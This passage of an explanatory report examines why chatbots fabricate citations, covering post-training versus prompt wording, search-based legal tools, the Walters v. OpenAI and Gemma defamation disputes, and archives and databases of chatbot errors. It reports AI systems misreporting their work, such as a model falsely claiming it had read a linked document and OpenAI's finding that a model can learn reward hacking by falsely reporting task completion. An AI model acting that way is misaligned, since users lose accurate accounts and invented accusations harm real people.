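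To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the reward. They could train two copies of a model, rewarding one for the number of citations and the other for citations that exist, and compare the results. Naboulsi did not do this, and answers the paper's question about reward hacking with "possibly, but not proven". That answer is fair, and instruction-following currently explains more of the evidence. Both explanations attribute the behaviour to post-training, but they differ over what the model learned from it.

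The models also have some of the information they would need to abstain. In the smaller Tülu 3, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity distinguished fake citations from real ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier trained to recognise false statements in general scored 0.43 on the same citations, which was no better than chance. Naboulsi cautions against concluding that the model knows a citation is fake, but developers could try to train a model to abstain in response to the signal the first classifier detected.

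Post-training doesn't have to produce a model that always supplies a reference. Some commercial models already abstain often, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Naboulsi's main experiment included no commercial or frontier models, and its largest model had 72 billion parameters, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Fake citations that nobody asked for

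Naser's prompts banned citations, so the lack of citations in the replies doesn't conflict with Naboulsi's result. The bare prompt didn't mention citations, and 67.7% of the replies to it included at least one.

Naboulsi describes citations in reply to the bare prompt as unprompted, but the questions may have called for them. Naboulsi writes that the questions about well-known works "ask for citations that exist". It is also hard to discuss a particular court opinion or medical review without naming it. The 67.7% figure is therefore probably much higher than the rate for everyday questions, such as how to treat a cold. The mathematics problems in *ResearchMath-14K* are a better test in this respect, and most attempts at them still referred to sources.

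Fake citations are "prompt-induced" in the sense that wording strongly affects their number and a ban can prevent them. But models also fabricate citations when nobody requests them. Among the post-trained models in Naboulsi's experiment, 39.5% of replies to the bare question included a fake citation.

### What "the user caused it" can mean

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the problem comes from the prompt, but Naboulsi's estimates have no single answer to that. A base model with a bare question produced a fake citation 9.0% of the time, and a post-trained model with a request for citations did so 73.7% of the time, a difference of 64.7 points. There are two ways to get from one to the other:

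- Changing the prompt first lowers the rate by 8.3 points, and post-training then raises it by 72.9.
- Post-training the model first raises the rate by 25.1 points, and changing the prompt then raises it by another 39.5.

The prompt accounts for about 60% of the increase or none of it, depending on whether the prompt or training is counted first. The request has a large effect only on a model that has learned to comply with requests, so the increase can't be divided into separate shares for the prompt and training.

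Anh-Hoang and colleagues propose measures that have the same problem. Their "prompt sensitivity" is the average distance between a model's fabrication rate with each prompt and its mean rate over all prompts. Their "model variability" is the corresponding distance between models given the same prompt. They treat high prompt sensitivity as a sign that the prompt is responsible for the fabrication and high model variability as a sign that the model is.

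For the base and post-trained rates in Naboulsi's experiment, the second measure, model variability, is 12.6 points for the bare question and 36.5 for the request. The effect attributed to the model therefore almost triples when the user changes the prompt. Model variability can also miss a fault that all models share. It would be zero if every chatbot fabricated citations in 70% of replies.

Neither post-training nor a request for sources is necessary for a fake citation, since some came from base models and some appeared in answers to the bare question. Among the original twelve versions, the highest rates occurred only when a post-trained model was asked for sources. In those cases, the user caused the fabrication in the sense that different wording might have prevented it, such as leaving out the request for two sources or adding that uncertainty was acceptable.

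A user who asks for sources isn't to blame when the chatbot makes them up, even though the request prompted the answer. If a student asked a librarian for two sources and the librarian invented them, nobody would blame the student. The person asking a chatbot usually can't tell whether it has learned two suitable works, and teachers and editors tell people to ask for evidence.

The user's wording matters much more when someone tries to get a falsehood, for instance by arguing for 25 turns or by running software that searches for a prompt that makes the model fail. A useful test is to give the same model an ordinary version of the request many times. If it fabricates about as often, the unusual wording had little effect.

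The company that trains the model can change how the model responds to everyone who asks for sources, while users can reword only their own requests, and many will never learn that they need to.

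## What the maker controls through web search, refusals and warnings

Besides training the model, the company sets defaults in the product for whether the model can search the web, how readily it declines a question and what warnings users see. Because of these defaults, the same question can get a fabricated answer in one product and an accurate one in another.

### From a question to a cited page

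Without web search, a model composes links just as it composes DOIs. Search gives it real addresses to copy.

The general method is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) explains it using the question of when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. The software first looks up the case in a legal database, then gives the model the details along with the question, so the model can copy the year instead of recalling it.

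Errors can enter when the software forms the query, when the search picks a document, and when the model reads or cites that document. In one exchange, Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, was asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, and went wrong at every step.

The tool searched for the judge without establishing that he existed. It found a real court order, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the word "judge" appeared nine times in about 900 words. The model then wrongly implied that a Judge Ellis had written the order, which was by Judge Brinkema. Finally, it cited the order as one of Wilgarten's notable opinions, though the order did not support that claim.

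Even a relevant document can mislead. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a case that was still valid. But the passage it used described the standard from *Casey*, an older case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a real case and no warning about the outdated standard.

Search doesn't stop a model from inventing text either. A tool from Westlaw, another legal research service, described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

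### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three such tools in the first half of 2024. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick the ones that produced errors. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. Their hallucination rate therefore includes ordinary legal mistakes as well as fabrications.

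The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without search. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two and answered 42% of the questions accurately. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately.

The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, looks better than it was because it gave incomplete replies to more than 60% of the questions, either declining to answer or leaving out its sources. If it hallucinated on at least 17% of all questions, more than 40% of its complete replies were hallucinations. The share for Lexis+ AI was about 21%.

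These rates don't apply to typical legal research, because about a tenth of the test questions had false premises and another third concerned points where the law differs between courts or had recently changed. LexisNexis also released a new version of its tool after the test, so its figures describe an older version.

The test showed that some of the advertising promised little. LexisNexis had offered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true if every link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would meet that standard even if it cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

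### What search added to GPT-5

OpenAI tested how search affected its models when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It used LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and measured the share of individual claims that were wrong. Human Progress' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* excerpts a *Nature* article that gives these results.

| Model | Wrong claims with web search | Wrong claims without it |
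|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 5.1% | 7.9% |

Search cut the error rate by about 43% for GPT-5 and 35% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Without search, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, which had an error rate of 1.1%, both made far fewer errors than o3 did with search.

Even if the error rate per claim is below 1%, a long answer is much more likely to contain an error because it makes many claims. If an answer has 30 claims and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992³⁰, or about 21%. At 1.4% per claim, it is about 34%.

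References are much harder for chatbots to get right than general facts. The same article reports that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, about half the rate of GPT-4o. That figure includes both fake citations and citations of real works with wrong details.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* also reports a test on prompts that resemble what people ask ChatGPT. With web search on, GPT-5's replies were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. This shows progress between models on ordinary requests, but users can't tell from a relative figure how often to expect an error, since a fall from 20% to 11% and one from 2% to 1.1% are both 45% reductions.

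All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has since released newer ones, such as GPT-5.5. The results also come mostly from questions that have an answer. Search helps less when the question contains a false premise. In the test by Do and colleagues, GPT-5 still missed about half of the false premises after receiving five documents.

### Questions about a missing image

Sometimes a model should reply that it can't do what the user asked. OpenAI tested whether its models would do this by removing every image from the prompts in CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time. GPT-5 in its thinking mode, which OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists as the successor to o3, did so 9% of the time.

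A chatbot can fabricate an answer even when the prompt contains no trick. Suppose someone asks which line in an attached chart peaks first, but the upload has failed. Any answer that names a line has nothing to support it. The user did not invent a subject or argue with the model, and may not know that the file is missing.

A correct guess would still be a problem. The model might name the right line because it learned about the original chart in training, but the user would think it had read the attached file. If the user had meant to send a revised chart, the answer could be wrong without any sign of it.

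OpenAI suggests that training is part of the cause, because a reasoning model can learn to earn rewards by falsely reporting that it has completed a task or by being overconfident. The much lower rate for GPT-5 shows that the behaviour isn't a fixed property of chatbots. OpenAI also found that GPT-5 was better than o3 at visual reasoning, so GPT-5 had not simply stopped answering questions about images.

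OpenAI made a similar change to how often its models decline to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini declined 1% of the questions on SimpleQA and its successor, GPT-5-mini, declined 52%, with no change in what users typed.

### What ChatGPT told a journalist in 2023

A refusal protects the user only if the model keeps refusing. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, on whose board Riehl sat, had sued the attorney general of Washington State. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives one party's account of the conversation, but it draws on the chat logs and Riehl's sworn testimony.

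Riehl first pasted sections of the legal complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation, pasted a link to the complaint and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.

Riehl entered the link again with no other text. This time ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and then described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl asked "can you read this" and repeated the link. ChatGPT said yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's.

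None of this was true. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT invented one and supplied a case number that belonged to an unrelated case. After Riehl objected that the reply did not match the document, ChatGPT told him the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

The two conversations are comparable because they involved the same user, lawsuit and day. ChatGPT was accurate when it had the text and invented a case when it had only a link. The version Riehl used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, could not open web pages and had no information from after September 2021. A product that fetched the page, or that repeated its first refusal, would probably have avoided the error.

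The next day, Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, and neither got the accusation again. This doesn't cast doubt on the original log, because an error that appears in 10% of attempts will be absent from two further attempts 81% of the time.

### How the court weighed the warnings

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists three separate grounds for the ruling, concerning the meaning of the reply, OpenAI's degree of fault and the lack of damages.

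On the first, the test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably take a statement as describing actual facts. A notice below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use contained a similar warning. The judge also relied on warnings specific to this conversation. According to the think tank AEI, the judge noted in the order that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

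Riehl had also seen ChatGPT give "flat-out fictional" responses before, and he had the real complaint. Partly for these reasons, the judge concluded that a reasonable user in his position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.

Riehl was less certain than this suggests. In a footnote to its memorandum, OpenAI acknowledges his testimony that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT might be describing another lawsuit against Walters, found in files that were not public. He searched online for the accusation and called the head of the foundation. The ABA Journal reports that he took about an hour and a half to establish that the claims were false. Someone without his contacts or a copy of the complaint could have had much more trouble doing so.

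Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make things up. The judge answered that this would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that she found OpenAI had exercised reasonable care, both by working to reduce fabrication and by warning users about it.

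Walters was also a public figure, so he had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He did not rebut OpenAI's expert on the company's efforts to prevent errors. On damages, he conceded that he had suffered no actual harm.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman, a critic of the lawsuit, thinks the case was too weak to settle much. He observes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing such cases. He also doubts that industry practice is a demanding test for OpenAI, which is large enough to set that practice itself.

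The ruling may also hold up less well over time. Tedone (2026) argues in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that as people trust chatbots more, courts may find it harder to assume that users don't take the replies as fact. The legal advice in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* is already that disclaimers alone are not enough and that companies should correct false statements quickly once someone reports them.

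A permanent warning also doesn't help readers tell accurate answers from fabricated ones, because it appears beside both. ChatGPT's first reply to Riehl was far more useful because it identified the document the model could not read, but later replies contradicted the first one.

### The question about Senator Blackburn

Google's Gemma is a family of open models that developers can download and build into their own software. In October 2025, someone asked a Gemma model, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Nobody had accused Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, of rape.

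Gemma replied that during Blackburn's 1987 campaign for the state senate, a state trooper had accused her of pressuring him to obtain drugs and of non-consensual acts. The trooper did not exist, and the campaign was in 1998. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Gemma had also supplied links to supposed news articles, but that the links led to error pages and unrelated stories.

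The question could be answered with a simple "no" because it did not take the accusation for granted. The same was true of the prompts in Jung and Gonen's test that asked whether an invented thing existed, and Gemma 3 12B often failed those too.

The next day, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google said that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool and that AI Studio was for developers, who had to attest that they were developers to use it. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface. Google's *Intended Use Statement* likewise describes Gemma as "not a finished product" and makes users responsible for adapting it.

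That is a reasonable description of an open model, and it explains why Gemma might lack a consumer chatbot's protections. But the statement about developers concerns who should use the website, and a voter or journalist might type the same question into any chatbot.

In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) reported that Google had called such fabrications unavoidable in language models. She replied that Gemini, Google's consumer chatbot, did not make up an accusation when asked the same question. In her view, this proved that the harm came from Google's design and deployment choices.

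Her comparison supports only the claim that a Google product could answer this question without inventing a crime. It can't show which choice made the difference, because Gemini and Gemma are different models, and Google may have changed how Gemini handled the question after the first letter. A single reply also isn't enough to establish a rate.

Blackburn also accused Google of bias against conservatives. Her examples all concern conservatives, so they can't show whether Gemma treats other politicians better. Testing that would require asking the same questions many times about comparable people from both parties.

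She was right that removing Gemma from AI Studio did not contain the problem. Developers had already downloaded the model and built it into other products, and Google can't change those copies.

### Whether a provoked failure counts

Blackburn's first letter also mentioned Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who had sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its AI systems had falsely called him a child rapist and a shooter, among other things. In November 2025, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer called this "victim blaming".

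According to Dataconomy, Google complained in its filing that Starbuck had not given the exact prompts. That complaint is fair, because without the prompts nobody can tell whether he asked a plain question or worked for hours to get an accusation. One success after many attempts is weak evidence of what other users will see, as it is when software searches for a damaging prompt. If Starbuck was the only reader, the replies may also have done little harm to his reputation.

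The objection is much weaker when the prompt is ordinary, as the question to Gemma was. Someone who has learned that a chatbot accuses them of a crime also has good reason to ask it again. OpenAI made a similar argument about Riehl, writing in its memorandum that he "pushed" for a response. At that point he only entered the link again, as people often do when a computer fails to open something.

The user's purpose can matter in law even when it has no effect on the model. A defamation court has to consider who read a statement, who believed it and what harm it did. Walters lost on those questions, so his defeat is not evidence that ChatGPT was reliable. Both sides agreed that it had invented the accusation.

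On 24 July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The case can continue, but Starbuck has not won it. Walters also got past this stage in January 2024, according to his own brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), but he lost the following year. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the Delaware judge left the new legal questions about AI undecided for now.

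Starbuck claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and says he learned this from the chatbot itself. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. The judge thought it premature to rule out the possibility.

Such a confession is weak evidence. A model can make up an account of its own design as easily as a court case, and Bing gave Janelle Shane false explanations of where its fabrications had come from. Google's internal records would be much better evidence of what its engineers intended.

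In 2026, a German court went further than the Delaware court and held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). Google is contesting the decision. AI Overviews are part of its public search engine, so Google can't argue, as it did about Gemma, that the public was using a tool meant for developers.

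## Archives of chatbot errors collected by users

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, users began gathering individual chatbot mistakes in public collections, or failure archives. Lawsuits over chatbot errors leave detailed records because each side has to produce evidence, but most fabricated answers leave a screenshot at best. An archive entry's usefulness as evidence about reliability depends on how much it records about the prompt, the model and the user.

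### The first collections

One of the earliest archives was *Failure archive for ChatGPT and similar models* (2023), by the user giuven95. It is on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share files, under the name *chatgpt-failures*. The user created it on 2 January 2023 and last updated it on 7 April 2023. Nearly 600 people have starred (bookmarked) it.

The archive sorts failures by type, such as arithmetic, bias, logic, common sense and hallucination. A typical entry has a description of the failure, a transcript, the answer the chatbot should have given, and a link to the social media or forum post where someone first reported it. Fabricated answers are only one of the types, so a count of all entries would also include other errors, such as bad arithmetic.

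When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, giuven95 also added its failures to the archive. Some of these entries concern "Sydney", a chatbot persona that produced emotional outbursts as well as factual errors.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, opened a similar collection in January 2023. They announced it in the post *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, which the computing magazine Communications of the ACM also published. Users were already posting errors on social media, and Marcus and Davis found many of the users' tests more creative than their own. But the reports were scattered, and scientists outside OpenAI had no access to any errors the company had collected.

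Marcus and Davis also thought that a few examples were a poor basis for judging a language model. The same prompt can produce a correct answer, a wrong one or a refusal. A correct answer may depend on irrelevant similarities to the training text. They cited research in which models did arithmetic more accurately with a common number, such as 24, than with a rarer one, such as 23. No single scientist can think of every test, and the two had been probing these models for three years without checking whether the models could count.

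Public contributions help most with that last problem, because one example is enough to reveal a kind of error that researchers have overlooked. They help much less when a chatbot's answers vary, because a saved reply records only one of them.

To add an example, a contributor had to name the model, describe the error briefly, and supply a screenshot or the text. The form also required an email address, which the site did not publish. The type of error, a link, and further comments were optional. The form had no fields for why the contributor had typed the prompt, what came earlier in the conversation, or how many attempts it had taken to produce the error.

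Marcus and Davis acknowledged the collection's limits. It contained only errors, partly because another site, ShareGPT, already collected conversations of every kind. They called their list of error types "rough, arbitrary, and incomplete", and they screened entries so lightly that the collection included examples they did not find convincing. They also warned that anyone who repeated a prompt might get the same error, a different error, or a correct answer.

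Ali Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* is a similar collection in the form of a research paper. Borji posted it on 6 February 2023, and it had reached its eighth version by 3 April. It groups failures into eleven categories, which Borji says were "selected arbitrarily", and its examples come mainly from Twitter. The section on factual errors includes information that ChatGPT invented. Borji also notes there that the chatbot could give inconsistent answers when someone repeated a question.

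Borji also reused material from the GitHub archive and thanked its owner, Giuseppe Venuto. An example that appears in both collections is therefore only one observation.

### The first week of the Marcus and Davis corpus

Excluding a test by Marcus, the first 97 entries in the corpus date from 5 to 10 January 2023. Davis submitted 40 of them, many copied from other people's posts. Twenty-four entries are labeled "Misinformation / Factual Error", and only three of those descriptions mention made-up references or links. Many of the other entries are about mathematics, logic or physical reasoning.

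Eighty-nine entries give the model as "ChatGPT", without a version. This matters because OpenAI was already changing the product. After users posted sexist and racist output, it quickly patched ChatGPT to refuse the kind of request that had produced it. Davis notes in the entry for one of these examples that the chatbot no longer behaved that way.

The model field can be wrong even when it is filled in. One entry lists GPT-3 but describes a conversation with ChatGPT. Another lists "OpenAI Playground", a website for trying out models.

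Other mistakes also got through the light screening. The entry that lists OpenAI Playground contains a transcript of an argument about the price of a candy, but its screenshot and link belong to a different entry, in which ChatGPT invented a theory called "backward epigenetic inheritance".

The corpus also contains at least one duplicate. Max Little asked ChatGPT to explain scientifically why genes code for different types of stars, and it produced an explanation. Davis submitted Little's tweet about this, and Little then submitted the same tweet, so a count of entries would include this failure twice.

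Little deliberately used a false premise to elicit an error. Another contributor did the same by asking for a scientific explanation, with citations, of why water remembers substances once mixed into it. Notes on at least 18 of the 97 entries describe them as experiments. Other users came across errors without looking for them. A commenter on Marcus's post, who was mostly not trying to create errors, kept running into them while testing how well ChatGPT told stories.

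### Three entries examined

To judge what an entry shows about ordinary use, a reader needs to know whether the user was trying to cause an error, whether the entry includes the whole conversation, which model version answered, and whether anyone tried the prompt again. Three entries in the corpus differ widely in how much of this information they include.

In the first, Davis recorded a tweet by John Warner about seven references that a model had invented. Davis noted that none of the works existed and that their titles were curiously similar. The prompt field is empty, so the prompt, if it was recorded at all, is in the screenshot. The entry gives no reason for Warner's request, which could have been a test or an honest attempt to find sources.

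The entry lists the model as "Davinci-3", a text model that OpenAI offered to developers, so it is not direct evidence about ChatGPT. There is no record of a second attempt, so the entry shows only that the model could produce a list in which every citation was fake.

In the second entry, Ken McNamara asked ChatGPT when the USS *Indianapolis* was sunk. It answered correctly and mentioned that the ship had delivered parts of the first atomic bomb, but added that the sinking significantly affected the outcome of the Second World War. When McNamara asked why, it claimed that the bomb parts had gone down with the ship, which delayed the bomb's use. In fact, the ship sank after delivering them.

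McNamara eventually got ChatGPT to acknowledge the mistake, then asked again why the sinking had been so significant. ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer. The earlier messages were still in the conversation, so this doesn't show how it would have answered in a new one.

Only McNamara's later questions were meant to expose an error. The entry describes most of the conversation in McNamara's words and includes a screenshot of ChatGPT admitting the problem, so readers can't check the exact wording of the question that led to the false claim. The entry again identifies the model only as "ChatGPT".

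The third entry has by far the fullest record. Thera Crane, who had taken the idea from research on presuppositions, asked ChatGPT whether it was worrying that New Year's Day in 2023 would be a Friday the 13th. ChatGPT accepted the premise and offered reassurance about superstition. When Crane asked whether the premise was true, ChatGPT said yes. It then said that New Year's Day was on 13 January and New Year's Eve was on 29 December, and counted four days between them.

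Crane included all seven questions and replies, so readers can see that the wording was plain and that Crane did not press ChatGPT to agree. ChatGPT had already accepted the false date by the time Crane asked about it directly. In Jung and Gonen's tests, most of the newer models did well when asked directly whether an invented thing existed, but they had not already accepted it in an earlier reply.

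Crane's comments make clear that the purpose was to find out whether ChatGPT would "take the bait". They omit the ChatGPT version and don't indicate whether Crane repeated the conversation from the start. The corpus therefore has a complete record of a deliberate test but only a partial record of McNamara's more ordinary question.

### From a GitHub page to an incident database

Some failures from these archives later appeared in other records. In February 2023, Vice's *Bing's ChatGPT-Powered Search Has a Misinformation Problem* cited the GitHub archive for several claims, including that ChatGPT couldn't do basic mathematics or play hangman and had shown bias. The article also described the archive's newest entries, in which Bing's messages sounded frustrated with a user and depressed about being unable to remember conversations. Vice had not yet tested Bing.

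The AI Incident Database, a public collection of events in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did, then stored the article as report 2978 under incident 468, which covers reports that Bing's chatbot got facts wrong, including on contested subjects. A user's post could therefore pass from social media to GitHub, then to a news story, and then to the database, leaving four records of a single failure.

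The copies also lose detail. The GitHub archive aimed to include a transcript and a link for each failure, but Vice summarized several of the failures in a sentence. The claims about ChatGPT's mathematics and hangman are now filed under an incident about Bing.

One failure in Vice's article clearly wasn't the result of a user trying to provoke an error, because it came from Microsoft's own demonstration of Bing. Asked about pet vacuums, Bing listed a short, 16-foot cord as a drawback of a handheld model. Vice objected that the vacuum was cordless, "as the name suggests". But some handheld vacuums have cords, so the name alone doesn't prove Bing wrong, and archives need to cite sources for their corrections.

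Microsoft told Vice that the demonstration had used a preview version. Most entries in the Marcus and Davis corpus give less detail about the model, but this description is still too vague for anyone to test the same version again.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database has three main kinds of record. A report is a single source, such as a news story or court filing. An incident is the event that one or more reports describe. A variant is a separate event involving the same system, with similar causes and harm. Incident 468 has five reports, from the *Washington Post*, Vice and The Verge.

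Neither the number of reports nor the number of incidents is a count of wrong answers. In this incident, the short description alone mentions conspiracy theories and the plot of a film that doesn't exist, and the five reports describe further failures that several other users came across.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules for editors. The database collects public allegations without deciding whether each is true. To qualify as an incident, an allegation must concern a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, and harm or a near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience. At least one source must support the main facts.

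A false answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't qualify, and neither does a fabrication that stays within testing or a private draft. These rules would exclude most of what the early archives collected, including Crane's calendar and Warner's references, unless someone had used the false information with serious consequences. The invented film plot in incident 468 probably wouldn't qualify on its own either, but that event happened in 2023, and the current guide dates from October 2026.

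Suppose a chatbot invents a court case while helping a lawyer write a brief. If the lawyer notices and deletes it, there is normally no incident. If the lawyer files the brief, there is one. The chatbot has made the same error both times, so the number of incidents depends on how carefully people check as well as on how often chatbots fabricate. (Separate databases cover court decisions about such filings.)

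Atherton and McGregor are stricter about sources than the early archives were. They prefer primary documents, such as court filings, and independent reporting. Editors can use a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence, but should avoid untraceable screenshots. They must not guess which company made a chatbot if the source doesn't name it. This keeps unsupported claims out of the record, but as a result an entry may not identify the model, let alone its version.

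Sean McGregor, who leads the database project, once looked for a way to include everyday errors as well. In a comment under Marcus's post, he asked to copy suitable entries from the corpus as variants, which would not need full editing. Someone agreed in a reply, provided that the database linked back to the corpus. Under the 2026 definition, though, a variant must itself be an incident with harm similar to an earlier one, so a wrong answer about the price of a candy would not qualify.

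### What "unintentional" means in the database

Incident 468 is coded "Unintentional" under a classification based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers have described. In that scheme, a risk is intentional if it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal, for example when someone programs an AI system to deceive. It is unintentional if the outcome is unexpected, for example when a system develops a bias because of gaps in its training data. The code doesn't necessarily mean that nobody was trying to make Bing fail.

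Suppose one user asks Bing about a film they misremember and another asks about a film they invented as a test. If Bing makes up a plot for both, both errors would probably be coded "Unintentional", because Microsoft did not design Bing to make up plots. The code wouldn't show which user elicited the error on purpose.

The AI Incident Database lists 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other. The intentional incidents can't be counted as provoked chatbot errors, because the database covers AI of every kind. It places 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, where people typically use AI to deceive someone else. Only 105 are under false or misleading information, which includes incident 468.

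Simon Mylius generated these classifications automatically, and the database's account of the scheme is labeled provisional. One misclassified incident may matter little in a total of 988, but anyone studying a particular incident should read its reports.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the same incidents into intentional harm, such as misuse and attacks on AI systems, and unintentional harm, such as failures of the AI itself. A person who tricks a chatbot for a joke intends an error but no harm, so this distinction doesn't identify fishing either.

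*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes two further classification schemes. One, also from CSET, separates tangible harm, such as injury, from intangible harm, and actual harm from potential harm. When the paper appeared, 214 incidents had this classification. The other relates each failure to the system's goals, its methods and the technical causes. These goals don't include a user's reason for typing a prompt.

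### Collections in 2026

The AI Incident Database is still active, and smaller collections have partly replaced the 2023 archives. Promptshelf's *Hallucination Hall of Fame* lists 18 fabrications from 2022 to 2026. Each entry links to a source such as a court filing, a research paper or a news report, and the site rejects screenshots from online threads. Its entries are easier to verify than most entries in the 2023 archives, but it includes only cases that became famous.

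Tech.co's *AI Gone Wrong* is a longer, regularly updated list. It dates each event to the month it was first reported, which may be well after the chatbot gave the answer. Many entries in one month could therefore reflect a burst of reporting about older models.

A team at the City University of New York instead wrote its own prompts. CUNY Graduate Center's *Final White Paper* (2026) describes a public dataset of false or distorted answers about Black American and Puerto Rican history in the 19th and 20th centuries. The dataset, which builds on the earlier Black Knowledge Erasure Dataset, contains more than 150 errors according to one part of the white paper and 147 records according to another.

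For the new part on Puerto Rico, the team drew on historical archives and wrote questions beginning with words such as "who", "when" and "why". Its guidelines discouraged complicated, exam-style history questions. A program sent the prompts to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude and saved the replies. Three team members shared the first round of fact-checking, and the research lead then rechecked the results.

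Each record has the prompt, the model's unedited reply and a correction based on a historical archive, so readers can see whether the question contained a false premise and can check the correction. This isn't possible with many entries from 2023. The project's reviewers warned the team to watch for assumptions in its questions, since a question about history can assume a disputed interpretation.

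The team was looking for errors, so this is deliberate elicitation, but its questions are close to what a student might ask for homework. That makes them better evidence about honest use than Little's question about genes and stars. However, the program accessed the models through the companies' developer interfaces, and the consumer products may have different settings, including for web search.

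The white paper names GPT-5 but refers to the other two models only as "Gemini" and "Claude", each of which has had many versions. One team member wrote in *Still learning and navigating unique perspectives while affirming data* that 15 prompts produced 45 replies from the three models, which works out to only one reply per model for each prompt. The team published its data and code on GitHub, so others can at least rerun the same questions.

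Not every record is a fabricated answer. The seven error types include "Invented Figure", which fits the term well, and "Misattribution", which may involve a real person or work. Another type, "Erasure By Omission", covers replies that leave out something important, which can badly mislead a student even when nothing in the reply is invented.

The project's website also has charts comparing the models' hallucination rates. The 147 records contain only errors, so they aren't enough to calculate those rates. If one model has 60 records and another has 40, readers can call the first less reliable only if both models answered the same questions or the comparison adjusts for the difference.

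The team has paid for the website's hosting until about May 2027 and has no firm plans beyond that. It has also saved a copy of the site in the Wayback Machine, so the records should remain available even if the site closes.

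## Databases of court decisions involving invented citations

Readers of a user-submitted archive of chatbot errors have to work out for themselves whether an answer was wrong. Court decisions are better documented because the opposing party and the court have a reason to check the citations in a legal brief. In *Grimmer v. Citibank* (2025), a plaintiff without a lawyer cited numerous cases that did not exist. The bank pointed this out in its reply, the plaintiff admitted relying on an AI drafting tool, and the court confirmed that several of the cases did not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, lists the decision in his public database of such cases.

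A legal citation gives the location of a published court decision. For example, "216 F.3d 659" means page 659 of volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. Anyone can look up a citation with a free tool on the website CourtListener to see which case it leads to, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The developer version of the tool checks citations against more than 18 million on file.

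Opposing lawyers sometimes miss fake cases. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a New York appeal in which the court asked the city's lawyer why she had not reported the fabrications in the plaintiff's brief. She replied that she had read the brief but focused on the part about the city.

### Mata v. Avianca

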